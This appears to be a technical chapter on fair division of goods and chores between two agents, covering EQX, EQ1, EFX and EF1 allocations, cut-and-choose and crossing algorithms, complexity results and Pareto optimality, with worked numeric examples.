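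Filling an entry can require looking up to about H earlier entries. For example, if the new item becomes agent 1's least valuable good, her previous least valuable good could have had any value at least as large. The total running time is therefore O(m³H⁷). Checking the final entries takes only O(m²H⁶) time.

For 60 items with values up to 10, m³H⁷ is about 2 × 10¹², whereas there are about 10¹⁸ allocations. Adding ten items multiplies the bound by about 1.6 and the number of allocations by 1,024. But each digit added to the values multiplies the bound by 10⁷, so the running time is exponential in the number of digits.

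The NP-hardness is therefore weak. The reduction from Partition produces difficult instances only when the integers are large. If all values are bounded by a polynomial in the number of items, the table gives an answer in polynomial time.

The exponent 7 is larger than necessary for two agents. A search for an EQX allocation in which agent 1 is ahead or level only needs to track her lead and the size of the smallest item to which the EQX condition applies, which is either a good in her bundle or a chore in agent 2's. The allocation is EQX if the lead is no larger than that size. There are on the order of mH possible leads and H possible sizes, so the search takes O(m²H²) time over m items. A second run with the agents' roles reversed covers allocations in which agent 2 is ahead.

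The larger table also works for any fixed number of agents c, in O(m^(c+1)H^(3c+1)) time. It is hard to entirely avoid exponents that grow with c, because the problem is strongly NP-hard when the number of agents is part of the input.

### Finding the best EQX allocation

Some EQX allocations can be better for both agents than others. For the list 1, 2, 3, both agents can end up with 5, 6 or 7, depending on who holds x1 and x2. An algorithm that stops at the first EQX allocation it finds may give both agents 5.

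Hosseini and Sethia use a similar dynamic program to find an EQX allocation that maximizes either utilitarian welfare, the average of the agents' values, or egalitarian welfare, the lowest of their values. Their table also records each bundle's value, its least valuable good and its mildest chore. The algorithm discards the final entries that fail EQX and chooses the best remaining one. For the list 1, 2, 3, this gives each agent 7 under either measure.

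This algorithm also runs in pseudo-polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. A polynomial-time version is unlikely. Hosseini and Sethia cite a proof by Ankang Sun, Bo Chen and Xuan Vinh Doan that maximizing either kind of welfare among EQ1 allocations is weakly NP-hard for a fixed number of agents, even when all items are goods.

### How much depends on the definition

The three-item counterexample relies on EQX testing both the richer agent's goods and the poorer agent's chores. The weaker notion EQX*, from Bilò and colleagues, requires only one of these tests to succeed. If agent 1 gets x3 and agent 2 gets the other two items, their values are 100 and 0. Agent 1's only good is x3, and removing it closes the gap, so the allocation is EQX*, even though removing agent 2's chore, x1, leaves a gap of 99.

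The allocation that gives x2 and x3 to agent 1 is also EQX*, because x3 is again her only good. The two allocations in which agent 1 holds both x1 and x3 are not EQX*, because removing x1 from her bundle doesn't close the gap and agent 2 has no chores to remove.

EQX* therefore accepts an allocation here only if the poorer agent gets the small item, which she does not want and the richer agent does. Moving x1 from agent 2 to agent 1 raises both agents' values, from 100 and 0 to 101 and 1. The gap is the same, but the allocation is no longer EQX*. The weaker definition restores existence in this instance only by allowing allocations that both agents would want to change.

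By contrast, the allocation with values 101 and 1 is EFX. Agent 2 envies agent 1, but she considers x1 a chore, so x3 is the only good she sees in agent 1's bundle. Removing x3 ends her envy.

Some subjective valuations have no EQX* allocation. Bilò and colleagues note that every EQX* allocation is EQ1, and the earlier example of Alice and Bob, in which one wants both items and the other wants neither, has no EQ1 allocation.

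The counterexample also depends on the agents disliking the items they do not want, rather than valuing them at 0. If x1 were worth 0 to agent 2 and x2 were worth 0 to agent 1, the valuations would be objective, and giving x3 to agent 1 and the other two items to agent 2 would be EQX. The agents' values would be 100 and 1, but removing x3 would close the gap, and agent 2 would have no chores to remove.

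## EQ1 for two agents

EQ1 is easier to satisfy than EQX, because a single well-chosen removal is enough. Two agents who disagree can still have no EQ1 allocation, as in Hosseini and Sethia's example of Alice, who values two items at −1 each, and Bob, who values them at 1 each. The items are interchangeable, so there are only three divisions to check:

| Bob gets | Values of Bob and Alice | Best single removal | Values after it |
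|---|---|---|---|
| both items | 2 and 0 | one of Bob's items | 1 and 0 |
| one item | 1 and −1 | either item | 0 and −1, or 1 and 0 |
| nothing | 0 and −2 | one of Alice's items | 0 and −1 |

Suppose Bob values every item at 1 and the other agent values every item at −1. Each item then adds 1 to Bob's lead whoever gets it, so with two items he is ahead by 2 in every allocation, and with m items he is ahead by m. Removing one item reduces his lead by only 1, so an EQ1 allocation exists only if m is 1.

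Nothing in this instance pulls the other way, as an objective item could.

### Adding the items that agents agree about

When every item is objective, EQ1 is easy to achieve. Barman and colleagues go through the items in any order, giving each good to the currently poorest agent and each chore to the currently richest. Their EQX algorithm, by contrast, has to place large items first.

Hosseini and Sethia turn the same rule into a completion lemma. If a partial allocation is EQ1 and only objective items remain, the rule can hand out the rest without losing EQ1. The proof checks a single step and works for any number of agents. Suppose the poorest agent, p, receives a good g. Only comparisons between p and the others can change, so consider any other agent i, whose value was at least p's.

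- If p is still behind i, the removal that closed the gap before still closes it, because g cannot have lowered p's value.
- If p has overtaken i, removing g takes p back to her old value, which was no higher than i's.

The argument for a chore is symmetric. If the richest agent receives a chore and stays ahead of i, removing the same item as before still satisfies EQ1 between them. If she falls behind i, removing the chore restores her old value, which was at least i's.

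The empty allocation is EQ1, so the lemma gives an EQ1 allocation for every instance with objective valuations, even if the agents' totals differ in sign. The proof uses only that a good never lowers a bundle's value and a chore never raises it, so it does not need additivity. Bilò and colleagues prove the result for non-additive objective valuations with a version that allocates all the goods before the chores.

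The lemma reduces the problem to the subjective items. If some partial allocation places all of them and is EQ1, the rest is routine.

### When goods and chores have matching totals

Hosseini and Sethia use the lemma to find an EQ1 allocation for any two agents with type-normalized additive valuations. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Give each subjective item to the agent who wants it.
2. If one agent is behind, let her take objective goods, her favourite first, until she has caught up.
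3. Hand out the remaining items by the completion rule.

Type-normalization guarantees that the second stage succeeds. Let G be the common total of each agent's goods, and suppose that after the first stage agent 1 has value u₁ and agent 2 has the smaller value u₂. Each agent holds only goods at this point, so u₁ is at most G. Agent 2 values the goods still available at G − u₂, which is at least u₁ − u₂, so she can catch up by taking goods from among them. The partial allocation is EQ1 as soon as she does, because removing the last good she took would leave her behind again.

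Ann and Ben, who were dividing a piano, a desk, the cooking and the cleaning, have type-normalized valuations. The algorithm runs as follows:

| Stage | Item placed | Values of Ann and Ben afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooking to Ann, who wants it | 3 and 0 |
| 2 | piano to Ben, who is behind | 3 and 7 |
| 3 | desk to Ann, who is poorer | 5 and 7 |
| 3 | cleaning to Ben, who is richer | 5 and 5 |

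In this case the result happens to be exactly equitable.

This method can fail to find an EQ1 allocation even when both agents have the same total value for the whole set. Suppose agent 1 values three items at 4, 4 and −8, and agent 2 values them at −1, −1 and 2, so that both totals are 0. The first stage gives agent 1 the first two items and agent 2 the third, for values of 8 and 2. There are no objective goods to give agent 2, and removing one of agent 1's items still leaves her with 4. An EQ1 allocation does exist, in which agent 1 takes only the first item and agent 2 takes the other two. Their values are then 4 and 1, and removing agent 1's item leaves her with 0. The first stage never allows this allocation because agent 2 holds an item that she dislikes and agent 1 wants.

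### Moving items across one at a time

Later in 2025, Hosseini and colleagues proved a much stronger result in *The Landscape of Almost Equitable Allocations*. Two agents always have an EQ1 allocation if they agree on the sign of the grand bundle's value. This holds for any valuations, including ones in which an item adds value to one bundle and reduces the value of another.

Suppose first that both agents value the grand bundle at 0 or more. If agent 1 values it at exactly 0, giving her everything leaves both agents with 0. Otherwise, the algorithm works as follows:

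1. Put the items in any order and start with agent 2 holding all of them.
2. Move the items to agent 1 one at a time, in order, and stop as soon as agent 1's value is higher than agent 2's.
3. If the current allocation is EQ1, keep it. If not, return the last item to agent 2.

The second step must stop at some point. At the start, agent 1's value is 0 and agent 2's is at least 0. If all the items moved to agent 1, agent 1's value would be positive and agent 2's would be 0.

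Let e be the item whose move put agent 1 ahead. To show that one of the two neighbouring allocations is EQ1, let a and b be the values that agents 1 and 2 give to their bundles without e.

- If a ≤ b, leave e with agent 1. She is ahead, but removing e takes her down to a, which is no more than b.
- If a > b, return e to agent 2. She is now level or ahead, because agent 1 had not yet overtaken her before e moved. Removing e takes her down to b, which is less than a.

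So e can go to whichever agent has the lower value without it. The argument works for any valuations because it compares only the values of whole bundles and never adds up item values.

Take three items that agent 1 values at 4, 4 and 1 and agent 2 at −1, 1 and 10:

| Items moved to agent 1 | Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 10 |
| the first | 4 | 11 |
| the first two | 8 | 10 |
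| all three | 9 | 0 |

Agent 1 first overtakes agent 2 when the third item moves from agent 2 to agent 1. That allocation isn't EQ1, because removing an item worth 4 still leaves agent 1 with 5 and agent 2 with 0. Without the third item, agent 1 has 8 and agent 2 has 0, so the item goes back to agent 2. The values are then 8 and 10, and the allocation is EQ1 because removing the third item from agent 2's bundle leaves agent 2 with 0.

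Suppose two flatmates with non-additive valuations divide three identical desks. Each values one desk at 4, two desks at 5 and three desks at 1, because a third desk leaves no room to walk. If agent 2 starts with all three, moving one desk to agent 1 gives agents 1 and 2 values of 4 and 5, and moving a second gives them 5 and 4. Without the second desk each would have 4, so agent 1 keeps it, and the division is EQ1. These valuations are not even doubly monotone, because a desk is a good for someone who has none and a chore for someone who already has two.

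The algorithm works with the items in any order, so the order can be chosen to suit the application. For example, if the items are shifts in a week, taking them by date gives each agent an unbroken run of shifts.

### The contrast with EQX

The same procedure works on the three-item instance that has no EQX allocation, in which agent 1 values x1, x2 and x3 at 1, −1 and 100 and agent 2 values them at −1, 1 and 100. The items move from agent 2 to agent 1 in the order x2, x3, x1. After x2 moves, agent 1 has −1 and agent 2 has 99. After x3 moves, agent 1 has 99 and agent 2 has −1. Removing x3 would leave both agents with −1, so giving {x2, x3} to agent 1 and {x1} to agent 2 is EQ1.

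The instances used to show that EQX is NP-hard to decide also contain x1 and x2, and in these instances both agents give the grand bundle the same positive value. The crossing algorithm therefore finds an EQ1 allocation for each instance in a single pass.

EQ1 is easy to achieve because it requires little. If one agent's total value is 100 higher than the other's, the allocation still satisfies EQ1 when she holds an item she values at 100, even if a different division would leave a much smaller gap.

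### Reversing every sign

If both agents value the grand bundle at 0 or less, we can negate every value, run the crossing algorithm, and keep the allocation it produces. Hosseini and colleagues justify this with a negation lemma, by which an allocation is EQ1 for a set of valuations exactly when it is EQ1 for their negatives.

Suppose agent i is behind agent j and removing item x closes the gap, so that i's value without x is at least j's value without x. Negating the valuations puts j behind i and reverses this inequality, so j's negated value without x is at least i's. Removing x therefore closes the new gap too. Negating twice restores the original valuations, so the converse also holds.

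Reversing the signs of all values preserves equitability but does not always preserve envy-freeness. When Ann takes the desk and the cooking and Ben takes the piano and the cleaning, each values their own bundle at 5 and the other's at 1, so neither is envious. After the reversal, each values their own bundle at −5 and the other's at −1, so both are envious. The allocation is still equitable because Ann and Ben still value their own bundles equally.

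The lemma applies to an example from Hosseini and Sethia's paper in which agent 1 values two items at 10 and −15, and agent 2 values them at −2 and −3. Both totals are −5. After negation, the values are −10 and 15 for agent 1, and 2 and 3 for agent 2. When the first item moves to agent 1, she has −10 and agent 2 has 3. She overtakes agent 2 only when the second item also moves. Without the second item she would have −10 and agent 2 would have 0, so she keeps it and holds both items. With the original signs, agent 1 has −5 and agent 2 has 0, and removing the chore worth −15 raises agent 1 to 10.

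Hosseini and Sethia use this pair to show that maximizing the lower of the two values does not always produce an EQ1 allocation, although it gives EQX when all items are goods. The allocation that maximizes the lower value gives agent 1 the first item and agent 2 the second, for values of 10 and −3. It is not EQ1, because removing either item leaves agent 2 behind by at least 3. The only EQ1 allocations give both items to agent 1, for values of −5 and 0, or swap the two items, for values of −15 and −2. Moving to either one lowers agent 1's value by at least 15 and raises agent 2's by at most 3.

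### When the totals have opposite signs

The crossing algorithm does not cover agents whose totals differ in sign, as Alice's and Bob's do. For additive valuations, a short argument is enough to decide every such instance.

Suppose agent 1 values the grand bundle positively and agent 2 values it negatively. The crossing algorithm relies on agent 1's lead over agent 2 being positive when agent 1 holds everything and negative or zero when agent 2 does. Here the lead is positive in both cases. It equals agent 1's positive value for the grand bundle when she holds everything, and 0 minus agent 2's negative value for it when agent 2 does.

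The lead may still be 0 or negative for some division in between. With additive valuations this is easy to check, because each item affects the lead independently of the others. An item x changes the lead by v₁(x) if agent 1 gets it and by −v₂(x) if agent 2 gets it. The smaller of these two numbers is the item's least contribution. The lowest possible lead, L, is the sum of the least contributions, and it is reached by giving each item to the agent for whom its contribution is smaller.

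If L is 0 or less, an EQ1 allocation exists. We can start from the lowest-lead allocation and move agent 2's items to agent 1 one at a time. The lead ends at agent 1's positive total, so some move raises it above 0. By the same argument about the item e, the allocation just before or just after that move is EQ1.

If L is positive, agent 1 is ahead in every allocation, so EQ1 requires some item x whose removal brings the lead to 0 or below. Removing x deletes its contribution from the sum, whoever held it, and the other items still contribute at least L minus the least contribution of x. An EQ1 allocation can therefore exist only if some item has a least contribution of at least L. If such an item exists, the lowest-lead allocation is EQ1, because removing that item reduces the lead from L to 0 or below.

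In both cases, an EQ1 allocation exists exactly when the items' least contributions, leaving out the largest, sum to 0 or less. Checking this takes one pass through the items, and the argument also gives a way to build the allocation.

The test rejects Alice and Bob's instance. Bob is agent 1, and each item's least contribution is 1, so the sum without one item is 1. If we add a third item that both agents value at 1, its least contribution is −1 (when Alice gets it). The sum without one of the original items is then 1 − 1 = 0, so the test accepts. Bob can take both original items and Alice the new one, for values of 2 and 1, and removing one of Bob's items makes the values equal. If Alice valued the new item at only ½, the sum would be ½ and no EQ1 allocation would exist, however much Bob valued the item.

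In the next instance the lead does fall below 0:

| | x | y | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's value | 5 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 2's value | −9 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Effect on the lead if agent 1 gets it | 5 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| Effect on the lead if agent 2 gets it | 9 | −3 | −4 | 2 |
| Least contribution | 5 | −4 | −4 | −3 |

The lowest-lead allocation gives x and y to agent 1, who values them together at 1, and z to agent 2, who values it at 4. Moving z to agent 1 puts agent 1 ahead, 3 to 0. Without z, agent 1 has 1 and agent 2 has 0, so z goes back to agent 2. The allocation is EQ1 because removing z from agent 2's bundle eliminates her lead.

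The least contribution is positive only for items that agent 1 wants and agent 2 does not, where it equals the smaller of the item's two absolute values. So an EQ1 allocation fails to exist only when the agent who likes the grand bundle also likes several items that the other dislikes, and the remaining items are too small to compensate.

Since the crossing algorithm covers equal signs, we can decide in polynomial time whether any two agents with additive valuations have an EQ1 allocation, and find one if they do. Hosseini and Sethia prove that the same decision problem is NP-complete for four agents.

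Additivity is essential when the signs differ. Suppose there are m ≥ 2 items, agent 1 values every non-empty bundle at 10, and agent 2 values every non-empty bundle at −10. No allocation is EQ1. Now suppose we choose a non-empty bundle S, other than the full set, and change two values to 0: agent 1's value for S and agent 2's value for the bundle of all remaining items. Giving S to agent 1 and the rest to agent 2 is then equitable. An algorithm that asks for one agent's value of one bundle at a time cannot detect the change until it asks for one of these two values. There are 2ᵐ − 2 choices of S, and each question rules out at most one, so the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with m.

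### EQ1 and EF1 in the same allocation

Deciding whether an allocation exists is harder when it must be EF1 as well as EQ1. In their paper on combining envy-freeness with equitability, Hosseini and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for two agents with additive valuations. The difficulty arises when the agents' total values for the goods may differ. For example, if one agent values each of four goods at 1 and the other values them all at 0, EQ1 allows the first agent at most one good. She then values her own bundle at no more than 1 and the other agent's at 2 or more even after one good is removed from it, so the allocation is not EF1.

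The same paper gives a simple polynomial-time method that achieves both when the totals are equal and all items are goods. At each step, the agent with the lower value takes the good for which her own value exceeds the other agent's by the most.

It works because of how the agents' choices follow a ranking of the goods by agent 1's value minus agent 2's. Agent 1 always takes from the top of this ranking and agent 2 from the bottom. The agents' total values are equal, so the differences sum to 0 over all the goods, to at least 0 over those at the top, and to at most 0 over those at the bottom. At every stage, therefore, each agent values her own bundle at least as highly as the other agent values it.

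Suppose agent 2 ends with the higher value, and let g be the last good she took. Her value was no higher than agent 1's when she took it, so without g her value is at most agent 1's final value, which gives EQ1. Agent 1 values agent 2's bundle without g at most as much as agent 2 does, so agent 1 does not envy agent 2 once g is removed. Agent 2 does not envy agent 1, because her value is at least agent 1's, and agent 1's bundle is worth at least as much to agent 1 as to agent 2.

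Cut-and-choose fails EQ1 when agent 1 values each of eight items at 1 and agent 2 values four of them at 2 and the other four at 0. If agent 1 moves first in every tie, the method in this section gives her the four items that agent 2 values at 0 and one that agent 2 values at 2. Agent 1 values her bundle at 5, agent 2 values the other three items at 6, and neither envies the other. A matching rule for chores also achieves EF1 and EQ1 when the agents' totals are equal.

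## Envy-freeness for two agents

Two agents with additive valuations always have an EFX allocation, even if they disagree about which items are goods, and a short algorithm finds one. An EF1 allocation exists for any two valuations, additive or not. Both results use cut-and-choose, which fails for equitability. By contrast, the same disagreement can leave two agents without an EQX allocation, and sometimes without an EQ1 allocation.

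### One valuation at a time

Plaut and Roughgarden (2017), in *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations*, trace cut-and-choose back to the Bible, where Abraham divides the land of Canaan into two parts and lets Lot pick one. If Abraham values the parts equally, he does not envy Lot, whichever part Lot takes. Lot takes the part he prefers, so he does not envy Abraham.

Indivisible items rarely split into two equal halves, so the cutter aims for a split in which either bundle would leave her envy-free in a relaxed sense, such as EFX or EF1. The chooser still has no envy.

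The cutter uses only her own valuation, and a single valuation is always objective. If she likes cooking, she treats it as a good in both bundles, even if the chooser hates it. In effect, she divides the items between two agents who both have her valuation. Any method that works for two agents with identical valuations therefore also works for two agents who disagree, because the chooser's valuation matters only when she picks a bundle.

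### An EFX cut for additive valuations

Barman and colleagues note that an algorithm for agents with identical additive valuations can supply the cut. It comes from Aziz and Rey (2019), in *Almost Group Envy-free Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Chores*, who designed it for fairness between groups of agents. For two piles, the cutter does the following:

1. Sort the items by absolute value, largest first.
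2. Go down the list, adding each good to the pile that is currently worth less and each chore to the pile that is currently worth more. A tie can go either way.

Ann values the piano, desk, cooking and cleaning at 6, 2, 3 and −5, and Ben values them at 7, 4, −3 and −2. The cooking is the subjective item. The table shows what happens when each of them cuts:

| Step | Ann cuts | Her values for the piles | Ben cuts | His values for the piles |
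|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | piano to the first pile | 6 and 0 | piano to the first pile | 7 and 0 |
| 2 | cleaning to the first pile | 1 and 0 | desk to the second pile | 7 and 4 |
| 3 | cooking to the second pile | 1 and 3 | cooking to the first pile | 4 and 4 |
| 4 | desk to the first pile | 3 and 3 | cleaning to the first pile | 2 and 4 |

Ann and Ben don't have to agree on whether the cooking is a good or a chore. Ann treats it as a good and adds it to the poorer pile, while Ben treats it as a chore and adds it to the richer one.

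When Ann cuts, Ben takes the piano, the desk and the cleaning, worth 9 to him, and she keeps the cooking, worth 3 to her. When Ben cuts, Ann takes the piano, the cooking and the cleaning, worth 4 to her, and he keeps the desk, worth 4 to him. Both divisions are envy-free.

Ben's last step was a tie, so he could have put the cleaning in the second pile instead. His piles would then have been worth 4 and 2, and Ann would have taken the piano and the cooking, worth 9 to her. Ben would have been left with the desk and the cleaning, worth 2 to him, and would have envied Ann, though the allocation would still have been EFX.

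The outcome therefore depends on who cuts and on how the cutter breaks ties. It can also waste value. When Ben cuts and each of them ends with 4, each would get 5 if Ann had the desk and the cooking and Ben had the piano and the cleaning. The adjusted winner procedure uses both agents' values to avoid this kind of waste.

### Why either pile satisfies the cutter

The proof is the same as for the two-way greedy algorithm, except that it uses the cutter's own values for the two piles instead of the two agents' values. It is simpler here because the items are sorted, so no item is larger than those placed before it. The gap between the piles therefore never exceeds the size of any item that must be checked for EFX. Sorting takes most of the time, on the order of m log m steps for m items.

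The cutter needs only an EFX split, not the most even one, which is NP-hard to find in general. For five goods worth 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the algorithm puts 8, 5 and 4 in one pile and 7 and 6 in the other, for values of 17 and 13. It does not find the even split of 15 and 15, but its cut is still EFX, because removing the good worth 4 from the richer pile leaves 13.

The same method handles the three-item instance that has no EQX allocation, in which agent 1 values x1, x2 and x3 at 1, −1 and 100 and agent 2 values them at −1, 1 and 100. If agent 1 cuts, she can put x3 in the first pile, x1 in the second and x2 in the first, so that the piles are worth 99 and 1 to her. Agent 2 takes x2 and x3, worth 101 to her. Apart from the agents' swapped roles, this is the earlier allocation with values 101 and 1, which is EFX but not EQX. No item can obstruct the cutter in the way x1 and x2 ruled out EQX,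 because she uses only her own valuation, under which a good raises the value of whichever pile it joins and a chore lowers it.

### Items worth exactly zero

Whether EFX is achievable depends on how the definition treats items that an agent values at zero. *Envy-free Relaxations for Goods, Chores, and Mixed Items* (Bérczi, Bérczi-Kovács and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four versions, each named with a superscript for the envied agent's bundle and a subscript for the envious agent's own bundle. A 0 in either position means that the definition also tests zero-valued items in that bundle.

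The versions differ when two agents both value one item at 1 and another at 0, because whoever does not get the first item envies the other agent.

| Version | Tests zero-valued items in the envied bundle | Tests zero-valued items in the envious agent's bundle | Allocations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFX⁰₀ | yes | yes | none |
| EFX⁰₋ | yes | no | the envious agent holds the zero-valued item |
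| EFX⁺₀ | no | yes | the envied agent holds the zero-valued item |
| EFX⁺₋ | no | no | all |

Removing the zero-valued item never ends the envy, so an allocation passes only if the definition does not test removing that item from the bundle that contains it. EFX⁰₀ tests its removal from either bundle, so no allocation passes.

Aleksandrov and Walsh (2020), in *Two Algorithms for Additive and Fair Division of Mixed Manna*, use the same instance to show that the strictest version can be impossible to achieve. They argue that an item everybody values at zero may still have to be allocated, because a website such as Spliddit, which divides belongings according to the values people enter, has no access to the items and so cannot throw any away.

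Cut-and-choose achieves each of the other three versions. Aziz and Rey's algorithm places zero-valued items last and adds them to the poorer pile because it counts them as goods. If the piles differ in value, the richer one therefore has no item that the cutter values at zero, so the cut satisfies EFX⁰₋. When all items are goods, EFX⁰₋ is the strict version that Liu and colleagues call EFX₀. If the cutter instead adds the zero-valued items to the richer pile, the cut satisfies EFX⁺₀. Both versions imply EFX⁺₋. The chooser has no envy, so all four versions hold for her.

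### EF1 for any two valuations

The double round-robin method achieves EF1 for any number of agents with additive valuations. For two agents, a result by Bérczi and colleagues needs no assumption about the valuations, so an item may be a good in one bundle and a chore in another, and the agents may disagree about every bundle.

The argument is a form of cut-and-choose. The items are in a line, in any order, and each cut divides them into a left pile and a right pile. Suppose first that agent 1, the cutter, values the grand bundle positively. When the cut is at the far left, the right pile contains everything and she prefers it. When the cut is at the far right, she prefers the left pile. So there must be an item e such that she likes the right pile at least as much as the left while it includes e, but prefers the left pile once e has moved there.

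She now compares the two piles without e and adds e to the one worth less to her, or to the left pile if they are equal. The pile with e is then worth at least as much to her as the other, but without e it would be worth no more than the other. Either pile therefore satisfies EF1 for her, and agent 2 chooses.

The other cases are similar:

- **Agent 1 values the grand bundle negatively.** Her preference switches in the opposite direction, and e makes whichever pile it joins the worse one. She adds e to the pile that is worth more without it. If she ends up with that pile, removing e from it ends her envy.
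- **Agent 1 values the grand bundle at 0.** She puts everything in one pile and nothing in the other.

*Fair Division Under Boolean Valuations* (Shah and Verma, 2026) distinguishes versions of EF1 by which bundle the item is removed from. The item always comes from the bundle the cutter envies if she values the grand bundle positively, and from her own if she values it negatively.

The following non-additive valuation of three items p, q and r, from Bérczi and colleagues, shows the method at work:

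| Bundle | nothing | p | q | r | p, q | p, r | q, r | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

With the items in the order p, q, r, the cutter compares the piles as follows:

| Left pile | Right pile | Her values |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | p, q, r | 0 and 4 |
| p | q, r | 1 and 3 |
| p, q | r | 3 and 0 |
| p, q, r | nothing | 4 and 0 |

The cutter's preference switches at q. Without q, the piles are p, worth 1 to her, and r, worth 0, so she adds q to r. If the chooser takes q and r, the cutter is left with a bundle she values at 1 and values the chooser's at 3, but removing q leaves only r, worth 0.

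She can find a switch by binary search. If she prefers the right pile at one cut and the left pile at a later one, her preference switches somewhere between them, so she can test a cut halfway between and discard half of the remaining cuts. With 1,000 items, ten such tests are enough, and each requires her value for only two bundles.

The published proof by Bérczi and colleagues uses both agents' valuations. If the agents prefer different piles at some cut, each takes the pile she prefers and neither envies the other. If they prefer the same pile at every cut, their preferences switch at the same item, and agent 1 can take the pile she likes less in a split where that pile still satisfies EF1 for her.

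The result also repaired a gap in the conference version of a paper by Aziz and colleagues, who had claimed a polynomial-time EF1 algorithm for any number of agents with arbitrary valuations. The algorithm processes the items one at a time, looking at how much each would add to each agent's current bundle. Bérczi and colleagues found an instance with two identical agents on which it fails. In their instance, one item is worth 1 on its own, two others are worth −1 each, and every bundle of two or three items is worth 1.

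The algorithm gives the first item to agent 1. Each later item adds nothing to the value of her bundle but would lower the value of agent 2's by 1, so agent 1 receives all three. Agent 2 values her own empty bundle at 0 and agent 1's bundle at 1, even after any one item is removed from it. Cutting the line after the first item avoids the problem, because the first item alone and the other two together are each worth 1. Aziz and colleagues later restricted their theorem to doubly monotone valuations. Shah and Verma still list EF1 for arbitrary valuations and any number of agents as open.

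### Why the total matters for equitability but not for envy

The EQ1 algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues also moves items from one side to the other and looks for a crossing, but it works only if the agents agree on the sign of the grand bundle's value. The difference lies in the two ends of the line. Write M for the grand bundle, and let agent 1 receive the left pile in the equitable case:

| | Gap that must change sign | Left pile empty | Left pile holds everything |
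|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | agent 1's value for the left pile minus her value for the right pile | −v₁(M) | v₁(M) |
| Equitability | agent 1's value for the left pile minus agent 2's value for the right pile | −v₂(M) | v₁(M) |

For envy, the gap at one end is the negative of the gap at the other, because both come from the same valuation. Unless both gaps are 0, the sign must change somewhere between the ends. For equitability, the gaps at the two ends come from different agents' totals, so they have opposite signs only if those totals have the same sign.

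Bob wants both items that Alice dislikes, so his value for his own share exceeds her value for hers by 2 wherever the line is cut. The envy gap measured by his valuation alone changes with the cut, from −2 through 0 to 2.

Envy-freeness is easiest to achieve when one agent values the grand bundle positively and the other negatively, because giving everything to the agent who wants it leaves neither agent envious.

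The definition of envy-freeness does not require the empty bundle to be worth 0. Shah and Verma study agents who may give it a nonzero value, such as a student who would rather take no course than a dull one. Adding a constant to all of one agent's values doesn't change how she compares bundles, so it has no effect on envy, but it can change which allocations are equitable.

### EFX beyond additive valuations

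Plaut and Roughgarden proved that two agents always have an EFX allocation if adding an item never lowers the value of a bundle, even when their valuations are not additive. Their protocol is again cut-and-choose.

*EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation and Two Compatible Valuations* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to make the cut. The cutter starts from any split. As long as the richer pile contains an item whose removal would still leave it worth more than the poorer pile, she moves such an item to the poorer pile. The lower of the two values never falls, and if it stays the same, the pile at that value has gained an item. No split can therefore recur, so the process ends.

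This method may take a very long time to end. Plaut and Roughgarden's exponential lower bound on queries for submodular valuations (those with diminishing returns) applies to it too. *The Frontier of Intractability for EFX with Two Agents* (2023) concerns the case where the computer has a full description of the valuations instead of having to query them. The problem still appears to be hard in that case, as Alkassar and colleagues cite a proof that it is PLS-complete. PLS is the class of problems that ask for a solution no single small change can improve, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for PLS-complete problems, the hardest in the class.

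Bérczi and colleagues prove the corresponding existence result when every item is a chore for both agents. They call their method pseudo-polynomial in one place and polynomial in another, but only the pseudo-polynomial bound can hold in general. Suppose two agents with the same disutility function v divide chores. EFX requires that removing any chore from the bundle with the higher disutility brings its disutility down to the other's or below. EFX would impose the same condition if v measured the value of goods, so a polynomial method for chores would contradict Plaut and Roughgarden's bound.

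Chen and Liu (2020) prove in *The Fairness of Leximin in Allocation of Indivisible Chores* that agents with identical doubly monotone valuations always have an EFX allocation of goods and chores, under a modified test for chores. The modified test adds a copy of a chore to the envied bundle instead of removing the chore from the envious agent's bundle. With additive valuations the two tests are equivalent, because both change the difference in value between the bundles by the same amount. Without additivity they can differ, because a second cleaning shift may be worse than the first. Cut-and-choose extends the result to two agents who disagree about which items are goods and which are chores.

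EFX can fail once an item may be a good in one bundle and a chore in another. Bérczi and colleagues prove this with the valuation of p, q and r above, assigned to both agents. Because the agents are identical, there are only four splits to check:

| Split | Values | A removal that fails | Values after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r / nothing | 4 and 0 | p, a good | 3 and 0 |
| p, q / r | 3 and 0 | p, a good | 2 and 0 |
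| q, r / p | 3 and 1 | r, a good | 2 and 1 |
| p, r / q | 0 and 2 | r, a chore | 1 and 2 |

All four splits fail even EFX⁺₋, the weakest version. Disagreement plays no part, since the two agents value every bundle identically.

The problem is caused by r, which adds 1 to a bundle containing only q but subtracts 1 from a bundle containing only p. Suppose the cutter starts with q and r in one pile and p in the other, and tries to repair the split. The first pile is worth more to her even without r, so she moves r to the pile with p. There r is a chore and lowers the pile's value from 1 to 0. Removing r from that pile does not end the envy either, so she moves r back, which returns her to the original split, and the repair repeats without end.

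The valuation is one value away from monotone. If p and r together were worth 1 instead of 0, every item would be a good, and giving p and r to one agent and q to the other would be EFX. The valuation is not doubly monotone, so the example does not settle whether EFX with the usual removal test can fail for two agents with doubly monotone valuations.

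## Fairness together with Pareto optimality

When Ben cut the four household items and Ann chose, each got a value of 4, although another division would have given each a value of 5. Pareto optimality (PO) rules out this kind of waste. An allocation is Pareto optimal if it has no Pareto improvement, meaning no other allocation that makes some agent better off and none worse off.

With two agents and additive valuations, PO decides where every subjective item goes. If the agent who dislikes an item holds it, handing it over makes both agents better off, so the item must go to the agent who likes it. The same holds if one agent likes an item and the other values it at 0. Ann must therefore get the cooking, which leaves eight of the sixteen allocations. Three of those eight still waste value, and these five are Pareto optimal:

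| Ann's bundle | Ben's bundle | Values of Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| piano, desk, cooking | cleaning | 11 and −2 |
| piano, cooking | desk, cleaning | 9 and 2 |
| desk, cooking | piano, cleaning | 5 and 5 |
| cooking | piano, desk, cleaning | 3 and 9 |
| cooking, cleaning | piano, desk | −2 and 11 |

With three or more agents, Pareto optimality restricts the allocation less. An item that at least one agent likes must go to an agent who likes it, but several agents may like it.

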